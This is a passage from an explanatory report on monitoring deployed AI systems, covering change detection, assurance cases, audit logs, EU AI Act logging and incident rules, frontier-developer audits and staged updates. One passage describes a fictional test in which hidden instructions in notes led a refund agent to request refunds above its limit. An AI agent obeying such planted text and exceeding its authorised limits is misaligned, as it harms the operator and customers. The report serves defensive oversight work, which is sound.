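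The SPRT assumes that the error rate was the same from the start, so it is poor at detecting a change. If the tester continues through 1,000 correct decisions, the score falls to about 0.02. A system that then begins to fail must make two or three errors before the score returns to 1. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it would fall lower, so a long run of correct decisions doesn't delay the detection of a new problem.

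A higher alarm limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real problems. In the agency's case, making false alarms ten times rarer requires checking about 570 more cases. At 100 checks a day, that adds nearly six days and about 230 harmful errors. If the agency could learn the true result of all 10,000 daily decisions immediately, the added delay would be less than an hour and a half.

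The delay also depends on how bad the change is, and a mild deterioration can do more damage than a severe one before anyone notices it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method shrinks as the rise in loss grows. For the agency, even a CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would need about ten times as many cases as one tuned to a rise from 1 to 5. The smaller rise adds only 10 harmful errors a day, but over the longer delay these add up to more than two and a half times the total from the larger rise.

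Ordinary significance tests are also unsuited to daily checks, because they assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Someone who keeps checking a standard p-value is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing is wrong (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

Anytime-valid methods let staff look at the results as often as they like and choose the next cases based on what they have already found. These methods keep a score that behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. The score starts at 1, and as long as the system is acceptable, its expected value is never above 1, no matter when staff decide to stop. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. In some of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 20 cases were enough for a conclusion. For a system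 that will run for years, a limit on how often false alarms occur is more useful, and CUSUM-type versions of these methods provide one.

Monitoring should include checking a model's results, because a change in its inputs can make it perform better or worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that alarms should respond only to changes that make the model perform worse. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicted incomes in California. Average inputs shifted similarly in Washington DC and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

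Cao proposes checking more cases when the inputs change, but raising an alarm only on what those checks find. This reduces the delay in detecting faults. If staff check every hundredth case, a fault that starts just after a check affects 99 cases before the next one. Cao proves that, when checks are this sparse, no schedule based only on past results can avoid a wait of roughly this length in the worst case. However, a harmless change in the inputs can trigger a check of nearly every case. Errors can also rise while the inputs stay the same, so Cao adds a second trigger that depends only on the results. The evidence so far comes from simulations and two tasks built on US census survey data.

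### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These calculations all assume that a reviewer can tell at once whether a decision was wrong. If the agency learned of its errors only from appeals that took 30 days, 1,200 extra harmful errors would occur before it discovered the first one. A faster test would not help, because there would be no data to test during the first month.

Missing outcomes can be worse than late ones because the error rate may appear steady even as it rises. If every harmful error leads to a complaint, an agency that makes 10 such errors a day will receive 10 complaints. If the agency then moves its complaints form to a page that few people find, and people report only one error in five, errors can rise to 50 a day while complaints stay at 10. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from other research that people may not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or they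 don't know they can.

Some decisions also prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so its records can show how many bad loans it made but not how many good ones it turned away. The best remedy is usually for people to examine a random sample of all decisions, including refusals, and to publish the number of unknown outcomes next to the error rate. Under Srivastava's framework, the absence of warnings from an unmonitored part of the system leaves the safety claim unresolved and never counts as evidence for it.

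### Dividing a fixed review budget

Suppose the agency can do 150 reviews a day. On a normal day, a flagged case has a 7% chance of being a harmful error and a random case has a 0.1% chance. If the agency's only aim were to catch that day's errors, it should always review flagged cases first.

The agency still has good reason to keep, say, 30 of the reviews for random cases. If the detector completely missed a new kind of error that occurred at the rate of 5 in 1,000, reviewing 30 random cases a day would find one after about a week on average. Random cases are also the simplest way to learn how the system performs overall. Zhou and colleagues note that a sample of deliberately chosen hard cases can't be used to measure average performance.

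That leaves 120 reviews a day for the flags. This is enough for the usual 108, but when errors rise and 140 arrive, 20 go unread each day, at the time when reading them matters most. Srivastava's default is to escalate to a higher authority when the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. An agency could also plan for the busy days and use the spare reviews on quiet days for random checks.

Dividing reviewers among several systems is harder. Ideally, the next hour of review would go wherever it would prevent the most expected loss, but the estimates are often as vague as Srivastava's range of 252 to 6,912 units. Srivastava therefore proposes a fixed order: the most intensive monitoring tier first, then the most severe consequences, then the widest exposure. Any monitoring that the organisation can't pay for goes on a list for its governance committee, and the system keeps its tier, so that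 managers can't respond to a shortage of reviewers by declaring a system less dangerous.

Under a strict order, the top tier can use up the whole budget. The thousandth review of a stable, dangerous system may prevent less harm than the first review of a minor one that nobody has looked at since launch. Srivastava partly addresses this by reserving a share of the budget for random audits, chosen without regard to tier. These audits also test the ranking, because reviewers who look only where they expect trouble will find it only there, and their records will seem to confirm the ranking. A low-risk tool may need little checking. Six random cases a week come to about 300 a year, enough to support a limit of 1 in 100 if all are clean and the tool hasn't changed.

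### How often to check

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to monitor, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. Srivastava's default frequencies for the four monitoring tiers are illustrative and do not come from data. Nobody has tested whether allocating effort this way prevents more harm than dividing it equally or directing it at the most frequent failures.

| Tier | Automatic checks | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorisation |
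|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

An organisation can test these defaults against how quickly its own system could do harm. Suppose the agency will accept no more than 200 extra harmful errors from any one fault. At 40 a day, it has five days to detect and repair the fault. If repairs take two days, that leaves three days for detection. A daily count of the errors that staff confirm from the detector's flags would usually meet that deadline. A weekly check could miss it, and the rule of waiting for two errors in one day's random sample would be too slow, with an average delay of 11 days.

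For a refund agent that pays out within seconds, even the daily check in T1 comes too late for the first day's payments. In the formula, t is close to zero for those payments however good the detector is, so protection has to come from a limit that blocks a payment before it goes out.

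## Updating the safety argument as evidence arrives

A limit on refunds protects customers only while the reasons for trusting it still hold. Engineers have traditionally written those reasons into an assurance case before launch and then left it alone. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the reasoning behind this practice, which is that if operating experience forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. But systems usually change once they are in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) uses an aviation example to propose an alternative, in which operators keep looking for sources of uncertainty and revise their confidence in each claim as operating data comes in.

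### From a claim to an indicator

A dynamic assurance case attaches measurements to the assumptions behind a claim. The safety argument for DNV's autonomous ship relies on the claim that its vision model can spot obstacles in fog. Suppose the tests behind that claim used clean lenses and visibility of at least 300 metres. The case might then include these indicators, with thresholds invented for illustration.

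| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lenses are clean | Sharpness of a fixed mark on the bow | 80% of its value at launch | The crew clean the cameras and navigate by radar until they finish |
| The fog is no thicker than in the tests | Visibility sensor | 300 metres | The ship slows down and the crew take over |
| The model sees what the radar sees | Share of nearby radar contacts that the model missed this week | 2% | Engineers reopen the claim |

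The claim does not cover thick fog, so fog does not refute it, and the ship only has to stop relying on the model until the fog lifts. Too many missed radar contacts cast doubt on the claim, and engineers have to find out why the contacts were missed before anyone relies on the claim again.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI). *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that each SPI belongs to a particular claim, and that crossing its threshold counts as a violation of that claim. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions, while leading indicators, such as missed radar contacts, can give early warning.

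The same indicator can point to different faults depending on whether it changes in one system or many. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Keeping this distance supports the more important claim that the car won't hit them. If one car keeps getting too close, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument is probably at fault.

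In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Each claim can have a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95, and a lower score reopens the claim for review. They have built the part that redraws the argument when design specifications or their verification results change, but the part that would respond to a working robot is still only planned.

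### Updating confidence from counts

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to count successes and failures. Suppose the ship's vision model spots all 48 obstacles in its trials. If we start by treating every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the Bayesian estimate of the rate is (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), which is 49/50, or 98%. During its first months at sea, the model spots 147 of 150 obstacles. Across all 198 cases, the estimate is 196/200, still 98%, but the probability that the true rate is above 95% has risen from 92% to 99%.

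The claim looks stronger than before, even though the ship has missed three obstacles. The arithmetic is right, because a model with a 98% detection rate should miss about three obstacles in 150. But the calculation doesn't account for what the ship missed, and a safety engineer would want to know whether those obstacles were buoys or ferries. Herd and Heinemann describe a more elaborate Bayesian method, which Denney and Pai published in 2024. This method uses the updated probabilities in a model of the system's safeguards to recalculate the overall risk.

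### Making violations count immediately

Subjective logic represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. With r successes and s failures, the standard version sets belief at r/(r + s + 2), disbelief at s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty at 2/(r + s + 2), so the three add up to 1. For the ship, belief was 0.96 and uncertainty 0.04 after the trials. After the months at sea, belief is 0.975, disbelief is 0.015 and uncertainty is 0.01. The uncertainty value distinguishes a 98% estimate based on 50 cases from one based on 5,000, but belief has risen despite the three misses.

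Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty. After each batch of observations, their method combines the new counts with the old ones, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. As a result, confidence builds slowly but falls immediately when violations occur. They chose this over a strict Bayesian update because they consider a violation urgent and a quiet period only weak evidence of safety.

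They demonstrated the method on a detector for traffic cones at simulated roadworks. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the simulation, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. When the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hidden behind others, belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. After a short drive at night, uncertainty remained considerable because the monitor had so little data.

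The simulator supplied the position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The method also assumes the batches are independent, although the same few cones may appear in several batches in a row. In the published procedure, a frame with no cones nearby counts as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would increase confidence in the cone detector. Ignoring empty frames would fix that. Deciding what score should trigger action is harder because, with the penalty, the score is no longer an ordinary probability. Herd and Heinemann expect the thresholds for their indicators to need extensive tuning too.

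### Separating the evidence by operating conditions

An overall success rate can hide the conditions in which a system fails. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn, and weights the results by how often each combination occurs. If the sensor data indicate an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

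In a simulation of a detector with known failure rates in eight situations, the estimates came close to the true rates after 5,000 cycles. A second test ran an image detector on a public collection of driving photographs, where it found 65.3% of the 24,650 people pictured. Its estimated detection rate was 65.0% in clear daylight, but fell to 58.1% on rainy nights and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk.

The figure for fog comes from only 22 people, of whom the detector found 5. If those cases were independent, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 45%, which is still well below the average. But several of the 22 may have been in the same photograph, which would make the evidence weaker. An operator could reasonably keep the detector out of fog while collecting more foggy pictures. Similarly, a benefits triage tool that is right 92% of the time overall might do much worse on handwritten claims.

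This approach quickly runs short of data. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations and twenty produce more than a million, most of which would contain no cases. CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose a system succeeds in 9,800 of its first 10,000 cases and then starts to fail one time in ten. After another 1,000 cases, its estimated success rate would still be above 97%. A CUSUM would detect the change much sooner. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest grouping related conditions and discounting older results, but they have not yet implemented either.

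### Evidence that expires

Discounting evidence gradually suits slow drift, but a new model can make a test result irrelevant at once. Srivastava proposes a register that gives each piece of evidence a review date and lists the components it depends on, such as the model, the prompt or a safeguard. The team labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the team grades the size of the change, and this grade and the dependency's label together determine what happens to the evidence.

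| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No action | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No action | No action | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the system's existing authorisation until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported is unresolved again. If the authorisation relied on that evidence, whoever approved the system has to reconsider the decision. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a team can't avoid work by leaving the list blank.

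In Srivastava's fictional example, testers hid instructions in notes that a refund agent would read. In 3 of 20 attempts, the agent followed them and requested a refund above its limit. The developers then added an independent check on the server. The agent could still make such requests, but the server blocked all 60 that an independent team forced through to it. All 60 attempts to see another customer's account also failed. Even so, the agent qualified only for a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets, because nobody had evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through.

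Four later changes would affect the evidence as follows.

| Change | Refund-limit test | Account-access test | Monitoring drill | Detection-delay drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the prompt | No action | No action | No action | No action |
| Minor change to the account-access check | No action | Retest | No action | No action |
| Minor model update | Retest | Review | No action | No action |
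| Major model change | Invalid | Retest | Review | No action |

It is odd that a new model invalidates the refund-limit test, because that test supports the claim that the server rejects excessive refunds whatever the model writes. This may be justified, since a new model might split one large refund into several small ones. But if the team had labelled the model "peripheral" for this test, the same change would have required only a review. The amount of retesting therefore depends heavily on labels that people choose, and Srivastava chose the labels in this example to reproduce a table that was already published.

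The register also misses small changes that accumulate. No single small edit to the prompt requires action, but after thirty edits the prompt may have little in common with the one the team tested, and the register would still list every test as valid. Srivastava acknowledges that the framework doesn't model cumulative change and leaves each organisation to set a limit on it. One solution would be to compare each new prompt with the last tested version rather than the one immediately before it.

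The register helps only if someone knows that a component has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that owners don't always control their suppliers' model updates. Hourly log-probability checks, like those of Chauvin and colleagues, could reveal a change, but someone would still have to work out whether it was minor or major.

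### Which decisions to automate

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes automating most of this work. Software would block any release whose evidence falls short of a written policy and, after a change, recheck only the affected parts of the argument. In an illustrative example, a chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 live answers. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software does both automatically.

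However, the errors in this example probably rose because users had begun asking about topics that the chatbot's documents barely covered, so the previous version might do no better. The software also calculates the accuracy of a merged document collection without testing it. It combines 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy with 2,000 new ones at 80% and gets 92%. Users would see that accuracy only if their questions were spread evenly across the documents. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the figure would be 87.5%.

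Bloomfield and Rushby say the argument for the most critical claims should be strong enough that new information is unlikely to overturn it. They accept indicators, and even automatic changes in confidence, for the lesser claims underneath. But if the indicators start to cast doubt on a critical claim, the assurance case was deficient, and lowering the confidence score won't repair it. A clean record can't replace the prior study of the design that they require, and the earliest users bear the greatest risk while the record accumulates.

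This standard leaves room for automation, mostly in restricting systems. An organisation can let software suspend a system on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm often causes only some lost service. Extending a system's authority because of its good record is riskier, and someone who didn't build the system should decide. Srivastava's register works roughly this way, since it records that a decision is needed and leaves it to a named authority. Zhao also proposes a signed expert review for questions that measurement can't settle. Even suspension needs thought in a hospital, where switching off a sepsis alert could endanger patients if nurses have come to depend on it.

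These methods are expensive to scale because they need human judgement. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at considerable cost and with frequent mistakes, and tend to overestimate how much of the argument a change affects. Zhao argues that software could check hundreds or thousands of linked claims in seconds, but that covers only the bookkeeping. If a new model invalidates 20 tests and each needs 299 clean cases, the team has to check 5,980 cases before it can rely on those claims again. Srivastava says the burden of keeping such records at scale is unknown.

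### How detailed the case should be

The work of updating a safety case is a good reason to match its depth to the system's consequence level. For an R1 tool that searches a staff handbook, one page would be enough. It could list the owner, the approved use, the model and one indicator, such as the number of complaints that would prompt a review. The case for an R2 drafting assistant could add a short list of tests and the components they depend on.

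An R3 refund agent needs a full safety argument. When a system could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires some evidence from outside the team that built or runs it, and approval from someone other than its owner or evaluators. The team must also write down in advance what would invalidate each piece of evidence. The US Defense Department's approach to upkeep would suit this level too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a system's assured status depend on continued maintenance, including revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

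At R4, more indicators won't make up for a weak safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the safety case to rely more on analysis of the design as the possible harm grows, with tests and operating experience as support. For AI, that analysis has to focus on the simpler components that guard the model. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set area. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and override the AI at the boundary, so the critical claim is about that software.

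## Records, audits and incident reports

A safety case covers how a system should behave in general, but explaining a single bad decision requires records that the operator made at the time.

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose a benefits office's triage tool puts a claim near the bottom of the queue, and the claimant loses their home before a caseworker opens the claim. An investigator would need eight kinds of record.

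| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, not just its general name | Whether the supplier had changed it |
| Configuration | Prompt, ranking rules and safeguards | Whether the office had approved this set-up |
| Input | The claim as the tool received it | Whether the eviction notice reached the tool |
| Output | The claim's place in the queue | What the tool recommended |
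| Tool calls | A query to the housing database, and the reply | Whether the lookup failed |
| Approvals | Who accepted the order, when, and what they saw | Whether anyone really checked it |
| Overrides | Any change to the order, and the reason | Whether a person moved the claim |
| Outcome | When staff opened the claim, and what followed | How much harm the delay did |

The office has to store the original output, because a language model may rank the same claim differently on a second run. The records also need a shared case number and reliable timestamps, since they usually come from several components. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a difficulty in monitoring. If the supplier holds the model's version history and another department runs the housing database, the benefits office can't answer the claimant on its own.

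*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) bases the choice of records on the questions an auditor will ask. It draws on two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits. The agency's legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded, while the system's operators wanted to follow the average confidence of its answers over time. The records therefore included version numbers, completion states, confidence values and users' corrections. The other project was a platform that pooled health data. One question was whether the software had checked people's consent before collecting their data, so the records had to include the result of each consent check.

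The weakness of this method is that the records will lack whatever nobody thought to ask about. An operator that writes its own questions can also leave out the awkward ones. The benefits office could let its complaints body write some of them, but nobody can answer a question first raised after the eviction if the office never stored the necessary data.

### How records can grow with consequence

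An organisation could match its records to the four UK consequence levels in roughly this way. The details are illustrative.

| Level | Detail | Kept for | Protection against tampering | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Usage counts and complaints | Three months | Ordinary access controls | The system's owner |
| R2 | Version and configuration; full records of reported errors and a random sample | Six months | A log that its users can't edit | A colleague outside the team |
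| R3 | Full record of every decision | Until the time for appeals has passed | A second copy that the team can't reach, with linked hashes | Internal audit, with outside review of a sample |
| R4 | As R3, plus saved copies of the software and safeguards | As long as anyone can bring a legal claim | Hashes lodged with an outside body | An outside auditor whom the team did not choose |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. If each log entry contains the hash of the one before, editing an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next. An operator who controls the whole log can recompute the later hashes to hide the edit, so an R4 operator should regularly send its latest hash to someone else. Hashes can't reveal an event the operator never recorded. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the number of logged decisions with a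 count the operator doesn't control, such as the number of requests on the supplier's bill.

Full records are a serious intrusion on privacy. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a day would hold 1.8 million records after 180 days, many describing illness or debt. If it kept full records only for the decisions that staff review, at 108 flagged cases and 30 random ones a day, it would hold about 25,000. But a claimant whose case the detector missed would almost certainly have no record to use in an appeal. This is a good reason to keep full records of every decision at R3 and of only a sample at R2.

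At R3, the agency can reduce the intrusion by replacing names with codes, storing the key separately and logging who opens each file. These measures help less with free text, because a claimant who mentions their illness and their street may be identifiable even without their name.

Checks for discrimination need even more sensitive data, since an office can't tell whether its tool ranks disabled claimants lower unless it knows who is disabled. The European Union's July amendment to the AI Act lets providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process such data to find and correct bias, if no other data will do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. The amendment also bars other parties from accessing the data. Read literally, this would exclude an outside auditor, who would have to rely on the operator's calculations.

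Storing logs does little for safety if nobody reads them. Software can check the logs against the auditors' standard questions every night and report any failures to a named person. Staff can also pick an old decision at random each month and try to reconstruct it. They might discover before a claimant's lawyer does that the housing database's replies are missing. Neither exercise is routine yet. Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe most AI audits as manual and one-off, and they know of no set of tools that covers the whole process. Their prototype implements only part of what they propose.

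### The EU's duties on logs and monitoring

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, beginning with the period of each use. For other systems, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could log thousands of routine events but omit the cases where caseworkers overrode the system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a common standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which could narrow providers'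 choice of what to record.

Providers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Other laws, including data protection law, can change the period. If claimants often appeal in the eighth month, six months is too short, and an office that had deleted its logs by then might struggle to argue that the period suited the system's purpose.

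Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. A council that rents its triage tool may not control any of the tool's logs. It can ask for a contract term that gives it copies, but a small council may lack the bargaining power to get one.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what they may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they should alert. For the benefits office, that means recording which caseworkers may reorder the queue and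 when they should do so.

Article 72 requires the provider to plan how it will keep collecting data on a system's performance after sale, and to use that data to judge whether the system still complies, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements for Annex III high-risk AI systems* explains. The original wording, kept in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The July amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation, but they also have more freedom to measure only what makes the product look good.

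The dates now in force are confusing because the amendment postponed some of these duties and not others.

| Duty | Listed high-risk uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and deployers' monitoring (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Providers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 August 2028 |

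Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as already applicable to regulated products. But the amendment also postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so for now no system legally counts as one. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), on the original proposal, acknowledged that some duties might apply without practical effect for this reason. It used a different article as its example, but the same reasoning fits Articles 72 and 73. Even after 2028, most AI will fall outside these rules. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

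### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report it immediately after establishing that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

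| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link to its system. More severe incidents generally have shorter deadlines, but the deadline for a long blackout is shorter than for a death, probably because a grid fault may threaten many more people while the authorities wait. To meet a deadline, the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

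The reporting deadlines count from awareness of an incident, so they do nothing about slow detection. The agency learns of its errors only from appeals, which take 30 days. If those errors amounted to a serious incident, it could wait another 15 days before reporting, and by then there would have been 1,800 extra harmful errors. The rule also gives providers some reason not to look hard for incidents, which the separate duty to monitor is supposed to counter.

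After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Engineers should therefore save the model, prompt and settings before changing anything. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

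Under the July amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it generally reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the reports to the national authority. There are exceptions for regulated products and critical infrastructure, among others. Under Article 73, providers of listed systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports but leaves records of similar failures with different regulators. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners already complain that too little information about incidents is shared.

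Providers still lack final guidance on what to report. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment.

California and New York regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, whereas the EU's duties depend mainly on how people use a system. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires them within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.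 Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer covered by both will probably plan its reporting around the 72-hour deadline, even if it knows little about the cause by then. Neither law would help the evicted claimant much, because the benefits office is not a frontier developer.

### Auditing frontier developers

Incident reports depend on a company's own account of what happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the best. The audits would cover the whole company as well as its products, because a model can cause harm or be stolen before anyone outside the company has used it. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit can give, not how dangerous the system is.

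| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about particular systems | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
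| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

At present, then, even a clean audit can't exclude the possibility that the company deceived the auditor.

The frequency of checking would depend on how fast each part of the company changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automatic monitoring for claims about how a model behaves through its API or how the company has configured it, since findings about these can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when one failed, much like the evidence in Srivastava's register.

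The access auditors need depends on the claim they are checking and the level of assurance required. It could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Companies have good reasons to keep much of this secret. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise it for them, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

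An auditor with full access may still be lenient with a client that can replace it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would choose their own tests. The main conflict of interest would remain, however, as long as the company pays the auditor. The proposal therefore calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for a body to oversee them, similar to the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI and could gain business if governments adopted the proposal. Their interest adds to the case for overseeing auditors, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

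Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Yearly audits suit governance and safety culture, but a developer that replaces its model every two months would release about six models between audits.

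## Releasing, staging and reversing updates

A yearly audit comes too late to stop a bad update, so an organisation also needs rules for how each change is released. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, a Google template, Thurgood (2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Updates also fix faults and close security holes, so refusing all changes is not a solution.

### One update from proposal to full release

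Suppose the agency that handles 10,000 cases a day has built a new version of the model behind its benefits triage tool, an R3 service.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | The team writes down what will change, why, and which version it can return to | Service owner |
| Trace | Engineers list the test results that the change puts in doubt | Lead technologist |
| Retest | Engineers run those tests on the old and new versions | Lead technologist |
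| Approve | The team presents the results and any open problems | Accountable senior official |
| Release to a few | Software sends a random 5% of new claims to the new version | Service owner |
| Watch | On-call engineers compare the two versions | Service owner sets the limits in advance |
| Widen | The share rises to 25%, then 100% | Service owner |
| Reverse | All claims go back to the old version | Any on-call engineer |

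CDDO's chart of responsibilities has no row for updates, so the last column is adapted from the chart's rows for evaluation, going live and monitoring. Under the chart, the senior official is accountable for going live, after consulting the department's assurance board. Elsewhere, CDDO gives the board the power to approve. Before a department has an urgent release, it should decide whether the official or the board approves releases.

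Reversing an update should need less authority than widening its release, because a needless reversal usually does little harm. But rollback, meaning a return to the previous version, doesn't undo everything. Claims that the new version put at the bottom of the queue will stay there until staff sort them again. Staff need the version number in each decision record to find those claims.

Small updates are easier to reverse. If the agency changes the model, the prompt and the ranking rules together and errors rise, it won't know which of the three to withdraw.

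### The same change at four levels

CDDO's reference model sets out how much work five kinds of change require at each consequence level.

| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or settings | Peer review and a log entry | Peer review and regression tests | Change board and canary | As R3, plus a rehearsed rollback and no changes during freezes |
| Retraining | Comparison with the old results | Repeat of the evaluations | Full revalidation and expert review | Independent revalidation, with provision for an external audit |
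| New version of the department's own model | Version number and list of changes | Repeat of the evaluations and a check on service targets | Canary at 5%, 25% and 100%, with a kill switch | "Quarterly re-certification supersedes" |
| Supplier changes the model | Tell the owner | Regression tests and a check for new bias | Pause, revalidate and update the public record | Halt until revalidation and the senior official's signature |
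| New reference documents | Spot check | Comparison of unsupported claims | Expert panel and factual tests | Experts, independent evaluation and a check of citations |

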